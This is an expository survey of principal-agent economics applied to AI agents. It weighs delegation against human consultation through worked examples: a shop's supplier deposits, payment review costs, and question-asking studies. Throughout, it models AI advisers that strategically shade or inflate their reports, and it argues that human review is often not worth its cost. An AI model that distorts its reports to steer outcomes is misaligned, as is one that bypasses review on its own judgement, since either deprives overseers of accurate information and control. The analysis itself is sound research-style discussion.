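# Scarce human attention and slow human decisions as reasons to let AI systems act on their own

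## Advice, delegation and the assumption that human attention is free

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files, placing orders or moving money. Whoever uses one has to decide how much it may do alone. Under consultation, the agent reports or recommends and a person decides before anything happens, which takes up her time and delays the action. Under delegation, the agent decides and acts without asking first, which leaves the outcome to a system whose choices may differ from hers. Economists have studied this choice since the late 1970s, with managers and employees, or investors and financial advisers, in the two roles. Their theory is a good place to start, in part because its simplest version treats the person's time as free.

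A shop owner might use an AI agent to pay her suppliers. Each month the shop sends its main supplier a deposit against the next order. The right deposit depends on stock, recent sales and the supplier's prices, which the agent has read and the owner has not. The agent can suggest £600 and wait for her reply, or it can send £600. Economists call the owner the principal, the party whose goals count and who can decide or delegate the decision. The AI system is the agent, the better-informed party that advises or acts. It might tend to favour deposits £50 larger than the owner would choose if she knew the same facts, perhaps because its training rewarded it for keeping suppliers content. That fixed difference is the agent's bias. Saying that an AI system "prefers" the larger sum means only that its choices, including its choice of words, tend towards that outcome.

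One such message a month takes almost none of the owner's time, but many agents, or one agent that writes a great deal, can send more than she can read. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2013) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The more a person could read, the more carefully she has to choose what to read. The standard model of advice leaves this problem out, but delegation can do well even there.

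### The standard model

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) sets out the version that economists most often use for illustration. The right decision is a number x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the shop, 0 is no deposit and 1 is £1,000. The agent knows x exactly, but the owner knows only the range. If the deposit is a, the owner's loss is (a − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent's loss is (a − x − b)², which is smallest when the deposit is x + b. The bias, b, is 0.05 for the shop.

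Delegation is easy to work out in this model. The agent always pays x + b, the owner always overpays by £50, and her loss is b², or 0.0025. (She could trim this slightly by forbidding the largest payments.)

Under consultation, the agent sends a message and the owner then pays whatever seems best to her. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, nobody can verify them, and they bind neither side. The owner does worse this way than under delegation, even though she keeps the last word and can correct for a bias she knows about, because the agent's bias makes the messages less informative.

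### Why the advice turns coarse

If the owner took every figure at face value, the agent would write £450 when the right deposit is £400, and get the payment it favours. Knowing this, the owner would start to subtract £50, and the agent would then write £500. These adjustments would never end, so once each side has taken the other's behaviour into account, the owner cannot work out the exact right deposit from the agent's figure.

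Vaguer messages are possible in equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing alone. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals contains x. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

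When the agent reports that x lies in some interval, the owner pays the midpoint of that interval. If x is at the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise it would misreport values of x near the boundary. The agent's preferred sum there is b above the boundary, so the upper midpoint must be 2b further from the boundary than the lower one. Each interval is therefore exactly 4b longer than the one before it.

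With b = 0.05, each interval must therefore be 0.2 longer than the one before it. Four intervals would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 available. Three intervals fit, running from £0 to £133, £133 to £467, and £467 to £1,000. The agent can credibly convey "low", "middle" or "high", and the owner pays £67, £300 or £733. The agent's message can be any length, but even from ten pages, an owner who understood its bias could learn only which of the three ranges applied.

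The owner's expected loss with N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss she would have if the N intervals were equal in length, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal, since the long ones at the top leave her guessing over a wide range. (Ottaviani's preliminary draft prints the first term without the square, but adding up the intervals gives N².) For the shop, N = 3 and the loss is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.0159, more than six times the 0.0025 under delegation. Taking square roots converts these losses into typical errors of about £126 when the agent advises and £50 when it simply pays.

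The equilibrium with three intervals is the most informative one. There is always another in which the agent's messages mean nothing and the owner ignores them, and there are others in between. Economists usually assume that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, which both prefer in this model. Wolitzky (2024) reviews some formal support for this assumption in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides.

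The whole argument assumes an adviser that shapes its messages to get the outcome it favours, allowing for how the reader will respond. If an AI system's figure is instead always £50 too high, whatever the owner does with it, she can subtract £50 and have the exact answer, which is better than either arrangement above. Economic theory cannot settle whether a particular system is strategic or merely miscalibrated, so that has to be tested.

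Wolitzky points out that full honesty is also possible with a small bias if x can take only a few separate values, because the agent can no longer shade its report slightly. If deposits came only in steps of £250, an agent with a £50 bias would have no reason to misreport, because the next step up would overshoot its preferred sum by £200.

### How large the conflict must be before advice wins

Subtracting the two losses gives 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3 in favour of delegation. That is positive whenever N is 2 or more, so in this model delegation beats advice whenever the advice carries any information at all. The formulas give these values for a range of biases:

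| Bias b | For the shop | Messages the agent can credibly send | Owner's loss with advice | Owner's loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £10 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | £50 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | £100 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | £200 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | £270 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.35 | £350 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.1225 |

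For small biases, the loss is roughly b/3 with advice and b² with delegation, so delegation's relative advantage grows as alignment improves. At b = 0.25 advice stops carrying information. Delegation still beats the owner's blind guess of £500 up to a bias of 1/(2√3), about 0.29, so between these two values she should let the agent decide even though it cannot tell her anything she would believe.

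The result holds because the owner cannot promise to follow the agent's suggestions, even though keeping control leaves her free to do so. Once she has the agent's figure, she will want to correct it. The agent allows for this in its message, which therefore conveys less of what it knows. If she hands over the decision, she commits herself to leaving the £50 alone, and the agent uses everything it knows. Her decisions with advice are right on average but imprecise in each case, while the delegated decisions are all off by the same small amount.

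Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed in a more general setting that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Suppose the shop owner already knows, from years of dealing with this supplier, that the right deposit lies between £500 and £600. Her own guess of £550 would typically be off by £29, while the agent would still overpay by £50, so she should decide for herself. With a £50 bias, delegation beats her guess only when her range of doubt is wider than about £173. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually lowers the principal's payoff unless the conflict is extreme.

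All this assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. If she is unsure of its size or direction, advice can become more informative, and either advice or delegation can be better for her, as both Ottaviani and Dessein worked out. Unknown bias is probably the more realistic assumption for an AI system that nobody has tested on the task.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions that AI agents bring to people are yes-or-no, such as whether to approve a payment. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies this case. A project is either good or bad, and the principal and the agent both get zero if it is rejected. If it is accepted, the principal gains R_G from a good project and loses R_B from a bad one. The agent gets an extra b from accepting a good project, so it leans towards acceptance. It doesn't know for certain whether the project is good, but it sees a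 score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good projects.

When the principal has no information of her own and the bias is small, advice and delegation produce the same decisions. The agent recommends acceptance above some cutoff score, and the principal does best by always following the recommendation.

For example, suppose one proposed payment in three is good, a good payment gains the owner 1 and a bad one costs her 1, and the scores follow the simple linear pattern that Garfagnini and colleagues use for their examples. If the owner could see the scores herself, she would approve payments scoring above 2/3. An agent that gets an additional 1 from each good payment recommends approval above 1/2, which lets through some payments she would have stopped. She still gains by following it, because the approved payments are worth having as a whole. Her average gain per proposal is about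 0.083, compared with 0.111 if the agent had no bias and zero if she refused everything. If she delegated, the agent would use the same cutoff of 1/2 and she would get the same 0.083. The approved payments become worthless to her as a whole only when the agent's extra reward passes 3. Beyond that point she refuses everything whatever the agent recommends, and delegation would harm her.

The result differs from the deposit example because the owner has only two possible decisions. She cannot make the small downward correction that set off the unravelling there, so the agent has nothing to guard against and its recommendation conveys all the information its own decision would have used. But if she always follows the recommendation, she gains nothing by reading it. Advice and delegation lead to the same decisions, so delegation would be better if her attention were even slightly scarce.

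The answer changes again when the owner has her own independent information about the payment, such as a phone call with the supplier or the memory of an earlier dispute. Garfagnini and colleagues compare advice with what they call conditional delegation, in which the owner looks at her own information first, decides the clear cases herself, and hands the agent only those where her information is inconclusive. If the agent may answer only "accept" or "reject", the two arrangements again work equally well. Under advice, she follows the agent in exactly the cases she would otherwise have handed over. The agent knows that its opinion counts only in those cases, so it uses the same cutoff under both arrangements.

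Advice is better than delegation once the agent can send a third message. If the agent can report "reject", "unsure" or "accept", the owner can set a different standard for her own evidence after each report. After "unsure", for example, she can accept if her own evidence is fairly good and reject if it isn't. Delegation cannot combine the two sets of information as finely, because an agent who receives the decision learns only that the owner was in doubt.

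In this model, requiring both the agent and the owner to approve a payment works less well than having the agent advise the owner. An agent that knows the owner must also approve can apply a lower standard, because its approval does damage only if she approves too. An adviser has more reason to be careful, because its recommendation is decisive only in doubtful cases.

### What people do in the laboratory

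These results assume that people have worked out the other side's strategy. In at least some settings, real managers delegate less than the theory recommends. *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016) describes a 2012 experiment by Lai and Lim in which participants played one game where advice was the better choice for the manager and another where delegation was. Participants largely chose as predicted, but in the second game a substantial fraction of managers kept the decision. Lai and Lim attributed this to managers expecting workers to be less than fully strategic, and so to unintentionally reveal something useful.

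Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, report a larger test with 466 paid participants at the University of Amsterdam, run in two waves, the first in 2014. A manager picks one of three projects, and only the worker knows which of four situations holds. In three of the situations, both want the same project. In the fourth, their interests conflict. The manager would earn 120 points from project A and 10 from project C, the worker would earn the reverse, and project B would give each of them 80. The experimenters set the chance of conflict at 25%, 40% or 60%. Managers could ask the worker for a message and then decide themselves, or they could delegate the choice, with the option of ruling out some projects first.

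They delegated in 37%, 35% and 29% of cases as the conflict grew more likely, but the decline was not statistically significant. When they could choose freely between advice and delegation, they delegated in 15% and 6% of cases at the two higher levels of conflict.

Timidity doesn't explain all of this reluctance to delegate. The payoffs imply that at a 40% chance of conflict, unrestricted delegation earns the manager 60 points on average, while always picking project A without asking anyone earns 64, so refusing to delegate was right. At 25%, delegation was a good option, worth about 72 points, but the equilibria with advice are worth between 67 and 74, so managers who kept the decision gave up little. When the experimenters imposed one arrangement or the other, advice gave managers significantly larger gains than delegation at the middle level of conflict, and the difference was not significant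 at the other two levels.

Advice did so well because workers' messages carried more information than pure-strategy equilibria predict. At the highest level of conflict, those equilibria predict that messages convey nothing, but the messages scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely they tracked the true situation. Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and lied when they didn't. In the conflict situation, only 2% to 12% of them reported it truthfully.

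Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers who take messages at face value may be enough to sustain this. Similarly, in Ottaviani's model, an agent that thinks some of its readers are credulous has a reason to send exact but inflated figures. If half of all owners are credulous, the agent with the £50 bias overstates by £100. Careful owners subtract the £100 to get the true figure, while credulous owners overpay by £100. If every owner were credulous, each would overpay by only the original £50, the same as under delegation, because an owner who approves whatever the agent proposes has delegated the decision.

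It is unclear how far this applies to AI advisers. The workers in Amsterdam were people, who may dislike lying, and none of them wrote to two hundred managers at once, as an AI system could.

### Where the missing costs matter

The models of advice above assume that the owner absorbs every message instantly and without effort, that the agent has an unlimited range of distinct messages to choose from, and that a deposit is worth the same whether it is sent today or on Thursday. Dessein and colleagues modelled scarce attention in organisations as the limited capacity of a communication channel, and they note that fast-moving settings leave little time to communicate at length. But everyone in their model shares the same goal, so it does not address an adviser with a bias.

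Counting the time and delay involved in getting advice matters more in some cases than in others. In the deposit example, the owner has no information of her own and cannot check the agent's figure. Delegation beats advice there even when advice takes no time, and counting the time and delay widens the gap. In the yes-or-no case without private information, delegation and advice tie, so even a slight delay favours delegation. If the agent's bias is so large that its advice is uninformative, the advice is not worth reading, and the owner should either delegate or decide alone. At that point, she should delegate in the deposit example if the bias is no more than about £290 and decide alone if it is larger. In the yes-or-no case, she should decide alone.

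The attention and delay involved in consulting a human matter most when the human knows something the AI does not, or can check what it reports. Consultation then has a real advantage, but enough delay or demand on her attention can outweigh it. An owner who remembers last year's dispute with the supplier adds something by looking at the proposal. But the model of conditional delegation assumes that she consults her memory on every payment before deciding whether to delegate it, which takes a lot of attention when there are hundreds of payments.

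Checking works in a similar way. Cheap talk is by definition unverifiable, but an AI agent can often support its advice with evidence, such as the stock count and the supplier's price list. If the owner reads them, she can find the exact deposit and her loss falls to zero, which is lower than delegation or unsupported advice can achieve. Compared with delegation, she saves the £50 that the agent would have overpaid. If finding the exact deposit takes her an hour, she may well prefer to let the agent overpay.

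## Working out whether a consultation is worth its cost

Whether a check justifies an hour of someone's time is a matter of arithmetic, provided she can put rough figures on five things. Consulting a person before an AI agent acts is worthwhile when

chance the AI is wrong × catch rate × loss avoided > attention cost + delay cost.

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. The loss avoided is the harm a wrong action would have done, less the cost of putting it right. The attention cost is the value of the reviewer's time and effort, and the delay cost is what the organisation loses while the action waits.

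Suppose an AI agent in a US company's accounts department proposes payments to suppliers. Two per cent of its proposals are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $1,000. A reviewer who checks proposals before payment stops 60% of the wrong ones, so reviewing a payment saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $12 on average. The review takes five minutes of the reviewer's time, which is worth $60 an hour, so it costs $5. That leaves $7 to cover the delay. If each minute of delay costs $0.50, the review is worth its cost only if it holds up the payment for less than 14 minutes. The review takes five of those minutes, so the reviewer has to start within nine. If she is in a meeting for the next hour, the company does better on average to make the payment without a review.

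| Change to the example | What a review saves | Longest worthwhile hold | Does a five-minute review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | 14 minutes | Yes, if it starts within 9 minutes |
| The AI is wrong 1% of the time | $6 | 2 minutes | No |
| The reviewer stops 30% of wrong payments | $6 | 2 minutes | No |
| A wrong payment costs $5,000 | $60 | 110 minutes | Yes, if it starts within 105 minutes |
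| The reviewer's time is worth $120 an hour | $12 | 4 minutes | No |
| Delay costs $5 a minute | $12 | 1.4 minutes | No |

The same rule gives the error rate above which the agent should ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the simplest version, in which the person is always right and delay costs nothing. The agent should then hand over the decision whenever its chance of being correct is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If labour costs $5 and an error costs $1,000, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.5%. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the cutoff rises to 0.83%, and including the cost of holding up the payment for five minutes raises it to 1.25%. Ignoring the reviewer's mistakes and the delay therefore makes consultation look more worthwhile than it is.

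### Estimating the inputs

The company can estimate the error rate by having someone thoroughly check a sample of past payments. Relying on the agent's own confidence is riskier. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

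The models also differed in how much accuracy they required before acting alone. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of 53%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. When the researchers trained a small model to write out the cost calculation, it made the right choice almost every time, as long as they also gave it an accuracy figure. Without one, it invented figures and its score fell to about 84%. So a model can learn the arithmetic fairly easily, but somebody still has to measure the error rate. These models are older or smaller than today's best, which may behave differently.

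Better AI lowers the error rate, and in the example a fall from 2% to 1% makes review cost more than it saves. Better AI may also lower the catch rate, if the remaining mistakes are the subtle ones.

The catch rate, which companies can measure by planting errors, also depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that checking takes more effort as it goes on, because the reviewer spots the obvious errors early and then has to recompute figures or consult experts. Suppose a reviewer would catch 60% of wrong payments in five minutes and 75% in ten. The extra five minutes would save another $3 but cost $7.50 in attention and delay, so the reviewer should stop at five.

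The loss a consultation avoids depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build these systems, recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including sending emails and making purchases. That is too strict if the reviewer's time costs money, because a $5 review of an irreversible $4 purchase costs more than it could save. But the loss avoided will probably rise as companies trust agents with larger decisions, which is a reason to consult more even as error rates fall.

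Reviewers' pay is a reasonable starting point for valuing their attention, though the right figure is the value of whatever else they would have done with the time. That value rises when many agents compete for the same person. The harm from a delay depends on what is waiting for the decision. A faster agent makes human review a larger share of the total time, but a 14-minute wait does no more harm than before unless something downstream could have used the result sooner. The agent may also have other work to do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent with unrelated parts of its task left to finish can do better by asking earlier, because the answer may arrive while it works.

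### Paying to learn the truth in the standard model

The shop owner's deposit involves the same trade-off. Suppose she can find the exact right deposit by spending attention worth h, measured in the same units as her loss. Delegating still gives her a loss of b², so full delegation is better when b² is below h, meaning the bias is below √h. If h quadruples, the largest bias worth tolerating doubles.

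Suppose a £100 error in the deposit costs the shop £4, so a £50 error costs £1 and a £200 error costs £16. If finding the right figure takes £5 worth of her time, she should delegate to any agent with a bias below about £112. If it takes £20 worth, the limit is about £224. Once checking costs more than about £33, the limit stays at about £290, because guessing £500 is then cheaper than checking.

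The comparison assumes that the agent's bias is the same for deposits of every size. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets the bias vary, so the owner loses the square of the bias on each deposit. If the bias grew steadily from nothing on the smallest deposits to £100 on the largest, it would still average £50, but her expected loss from delegating would be a third higher, because squaring gives large biases more weight. She would do better to check only the large deposits. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, prove that when the cost of checking is low enough, the best arrangement is a limit on what the agent may choose, with an escape clause.

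### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also block correct payments. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites evidence that experts reject accurate AI advice as well as accepting bad advice, and spend significant time reconciling advice that contradicts their own judgement. If the reviewer in the example blocks 1% of correct payments, and each mistake costs $200 to sort out, the review saves about $10 instead of $12, and the longest worthwhile hold falls from 14 minutes to 10. If she blocks 3.6% of them, the review saves no more than the $5 it costs, even with no delay.

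Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that an AI adviser should withhold advice that is not worth the expert's time. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result in a model where each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty and the person follows it only some of the time. The best policy is to advise only where the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. In both cases, the person still makes the decision when the AI gives no advice. An agent that acts without consulting anyone makes the decision itself, so skipping the consultation is safe only if the agent's error rate is low enough.

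A review is worth far more when the error it could catch would otherwise repeat. Suppose the agent has recorded the wrong bank account for 2% of suppliers, pays each supplier $1,000 a month, and nobody would otherwise notice for a year. Reviewing the first payment to a supplier then saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $12,000 = $144 on average, so the company could hold that payment for more than four and a half hours and still come out ahead. If the reviewer misses the wrong account number, reviewing the second payment in a similar way probably won't help much, because whatever made her miss it is likely still there.

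A review also helps the company estimate the agent's error rate. Suppose the company doesn't know whether the rate is 2% or 0.5%, and a typical review costs $9, including eight minutes of delay. Reviewing gains $3 a payment if the rate is 2% and loses $6 a payment if it is 0.5%. With 1,000 payments a month, it is worth learning which rate is right, but that takes many reviews. In 300 reviews, the reviewer would stop about four wrong payments at the higher rate and about one at the lower, which is only moderately clear evidence. The value of this information is a good reason to review a new kind of action more often than the rule recommends, at least for a while. Checking a random sample after payment can provide some of the same information without delaying payments.

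The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when one mistake could ruin the company. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a formula with separate penalties for interruptions, questions, faulty execution and loss of privacy, and adds a cap on the probability of a severe loss. The cap may require the agent to ask even when asking loses money on average.

### When to interrupt someone with a question

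The $5 in the example covers the minutes the reviewer spends on the payment, but she also loses her place in whatever she was doing. User interface researchers considered this problem long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses software in which either the user or the program may take the next step. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an email when the user opened it, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

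Horvitz assigned a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program did and whether the user wanted the service. For example, suppose that acting is worth 1 if she wants the service and 0 if she doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 1 respectively, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8. If p is the probability that she wants it, the expected values are p for acting, 1 − 0.6p for doing nothing and 0.8 + 0.1p for asking. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 29%, act when it is above 89%, and ask in between. If the user is busy and each question is worth 0.2 less to her, the program should ask only between 57% and 67%, so it would more often do nothing at low probabilities and act without asking at high ones.

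Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is also more disruptive when the user is concentrating, so the program needs a higher probability that she wants the action before it acts. That made sense for LookOut, which acted by putting a calendar in front of her. An agent that pays a supplier in the background doesn't interrupt anyone, so if the user is concentrating, that is a reason for it to ask less and act more, as long as she won't have to fix its mistakes.

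He also found that people preferred to spend longer on a long message before the program offered help, so LookOut could wait for a period that depended on the message's length. If the user ignored a question, the program stopped waiting and disappeared.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. The agent estimates how likely each possible answer to a question is and how much each would improve its decision. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose someone tells an agent to reorder "the usual boxes", and the agent is 70% sure she means the large ones. If the right order is worth $20 and the wrong one nothing, acting now is worth $14 on average and acting after an answer is worth $20, so the question is worth $6. If the right order is worth only $1, the question is worth 30 cents. A rule to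 ask whenever confidence is below 80% would make the agent ask in both cases.

In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in one set of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lost to the best alternative at the two highest costs per question, and at the highest it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly would not, on average, do worse by asking than by never asking. If the result isn't noise, the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also assign the same cost to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

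Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each failed search of the records makes it less likely that they contain the answer. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when they do, the first four searches have a 25%, 17%, 10% and 6% chance of success, if the earlier ones fail. Suppose a search costs 40 cents and a question costs $5. The third search is worth making, because a 10% chance of saving $5 is worth 50 cents, but the fourth isn't, so the agent should ask after the third fails. Wang and colleagues also charge separately for notifying the person and for her time in answering, so if the agent withdraws a question before she reads it, it incurs only the notification charge.

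*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty of 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the user had already answered it. Two human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the one with the higher penalty more tiring. The length of the questions predicted their judgments only slightly better than chance, so pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones. However, the annotators were reading transcripts, not answering the questions themselves.

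Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task, with another model playing the customer. The limits cut the attention demanded of the customer by 73%, 52% and 36%, and the agents kept between 86% and 94% of their score. Agents that asked nothing already scored fairly well, however, so the limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement from asking questions. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points out of 100 per unit of attention, so a limit suits users who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit.

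Without instructions about when to ask, models ask questions at very different rates. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that in 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through a task, although questions about the task's goal were most valuable about 10% of the way through. Telling the agent how valuable the user's time is can help. In *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from each question when its instructions described the user's time as more valuable. But Zhang and colleagues found that a general instruction to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%.

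Questions from better models may be more worth a person's attention. On telecom support tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The three models that asked most efficiently did best when limited to two or three questions, and the other five did best when limited to one.

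## What a short report can carry

An AI agent can save its reader time by writing less, but a short report leaves out some of what the agent knows. A report's message capacity is the number of different messages it could have contained. A traffic-light rating has a capacity of three, and a deposit between £0 and £1,000, written to the nearest pound, has a capacity of 1,001. A limit on capacity hardly matters for a single deposit, but it matters more when one report covers many decisions. If the shop owner has ten suppliers and can take in a report with a capacity of at most 1,024, the agent can tell her only whether each deposit should be high or low.

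Suppose first that the agent always reports honestly, although it would overpay by £50 if it made the payment itself. An AI system might behave this way if its developer trained it to be honest but did not correct its spending. If the report had unlimited capacity, the owner would learn the exact deposit and lose nothing, so advice would beat delegation. If the report can take only k values, the agent does best to divide the range from £0 to £1,000 into k equal parts and report which one contains the right deposit. The owner pays the midpoint, and her loss is 1/(12k²).

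Since the loss from delegation is b², delegation is better when b is below 1/(k√12). That is about 0.14 for two values, 0.07 for four and 0.04 for eight, or £144, £72 and £36 for the shop. These figures are also the owner's typical rounding errors with reports of each size, so she should delegate when the agent's bias is smaller than that error. An honest agent with a £50 bias should act alone if its report can take five values or fewer.

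A self-interested agent with the same bias can credibly convey only three ranges, so a limit of three or more messages changes nothing. If the owner limits it to two messages, the ranges become £0 to £400 and £400 to £1,000. Her loss rises from 0.0159 to 0.0233, and her typical error from £126 to £153. Delegation, with a loss of 0.0025, was already better, and the limit widens the gap. An honest agent limited to two messages would still leave her with a loss of 0.0208, so most of the loss comes from the shortness of the report, not the agent's self-interest.

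### Choosing what the few words mean

Equal ranges are best only because every deposit is equally likely. If most deposits fell between £500 and £600, the best vocabulary would divide that range more finely than the rest. According to Hertel and Smith's *Not so cheap talk* (2012), Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) studied how to arrange a fixed number of words so that two people with the same goals misunderstand each other as little as possible. Jäger, Metzger and Riedel (2011) looked at small vocabularies for situations that vary in several ways at once. In the best arrangement, each word has a typical case, and the speaker picks the word whose typical case is closest to the facts.

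A report may also be too short to cover every issue, and then the writer's and reader's priorities matter even if they agree on the right decision. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, give the example of a firm's owner who sets budgets for two products and has time to understand only one figure. His manager knows the ideal budget for each. She cares mainly about getting the total right, while he cares mainly about the first product, which is worth 98 points to him, and the second 2.

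If the owner used the manager's figure to set the first product's budget, she would inflate it whenever the second product needed more money, to bring the total closer to the right amount. She can therefore credibly report the total or the difference between the two budgets, but not the budget he cares about most. Either report gets him 50 of the 100 points. A manager who shared his priorities could get him 98, but the two might instead end up discussing only the second product, which would get him 2. If he let either manager set both budgets, he would get all 100, because either would choose the ideal budgets.

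An AI agent that summarises a complicated decision in one number may have the same problem. The owner can ask for a different number, but she cannot rely on it if the agent has a reason to distort it.

### When longer messages cost more

Message capacity is rarely fixed, because someone willing to spend the time can always write another sentence. Hertel and Smith add this to the standard model of advice. In their version, the agent's simplest message takes no effort, each more elaborate one takes more effort than the last, and the owner reads without effort.

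Even an agent with the same goals as the owner then tells her less than it knows. At the boundary between two neighbouring messages, the agent must still be indifferent between them, so the more expensive message must bring the payment close enough to the right figure to offset its extra cost. Its midpoint must therefore be nearer to the boundary, which makes its range shorter. With no bias, the squared lengths of any two ranges differ by four times the difference in the cost of their messages. The agent therefore uses elaborate messages only for small parts of the whole range.

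For the shop, a £100 error, a loss of 0.01, costs £4. Suppose the company that runs the agent charges it for the owner's reading time, at £4 for each step up in elaborateness. In the most informative equilibrium, the agent uses four messages. The free one covers a range £363 wide, and those costing £4, £8 and £12 cover ranges of £303, £227 and £108. The remaining errors cost the shop about £2.90 per deposit and the reading costs about £4.30, a little over £7 in total for each consultation. If the owner had left the agent alone, it would have paid exactly the right deposit. An agent with a £50 bias, acting alone, would have cost her £1.

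Charging a biased agent to send messages can improve its advice. Hertel and Smith give an example with a bias of £200. When messages are free, the agent reports "low" for deposits up to £100 and "high" for everything above, and the owner's loss is 0.0608. If sending "high" costs the agent £4, the boundary moves to £120 and her loss falls to 0.0569. At £8, the boundary is £140 and the loss is 0.0532. Without the charge, the agent's bias leads it to send "high" for nearly every deposit, so she learns little from that message. The charge makes the agent reserve "high" for larger deposits, which brings the two ranges closer in size.

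Delegation still does better in these cases, with a loss of 0.04. Extending the calculation shows that advice does better than delegation once "high" costs the agent about £25, and works best at £80, when the two ranges are equal. A developer might impose such a charge through a penalty in training, though a developer who could set the penalty that precisely could probably remove the bias instead. The charge also has to fall on the message that means "high", because in a second equilibrium the £4 message means "low" and the owner's loss rises to 0.0649.

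Duffy, Hartwig and Smith (2013), in *Costly and discrete communication*, tested the model with 48 students, in the case where sender and receiver share a goal. The sender saw a secret whole number from −3 to 3, and the receiver tried to guess it. Both earned up to 100 points for an accurate guess. The sender could send an empty message for free, "High" or "Low" for a cost that changed between rounds, or two words for twice that cost. The figures below are average points per round after the pairs' play had stabilized.

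| Cost of one word | Sender, predicted | Sender, actual | Receiver, predicted | Receiver, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.7 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| 30 | 72.3 | 47.2 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| 50 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 89.4 | 76.0 |
| 96 | 40.6 | −6.1 | 68.0 | 69.9 |

Senders used fewer words as the cost rose, as the theory predicts, but they still used too many. In equilibrium nobody sends two-word messages at costs of 30 or more, yet senders often did. At the highest cost they lost points on average, though sending nothing would have guaranteed them at least zero. Receivers did about as well as predicted at that cost, since the senders paid for the messages.

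For AI agents, the burden falls on the reader instead, because the agent writes with almost no effort and the reader has to spend time reading. If people send too much even when they bear the burden themselves, an agent that bears none of it has little reason to be brief unless someone penalizes it for taking up the reader's time, as Zhang and colleagues did for questions.

### Understanding takes effort on both sides

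In these models the owner understands whatever the agent sends. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, drop that assumption. The sender puts effort x into explaining and the receiver puts effort y into following, both between 0 and 1, and the receiver understands with probability xy. If either makes no effort, the receiver doesn't understand. Each has more reason to try when the other is trying.

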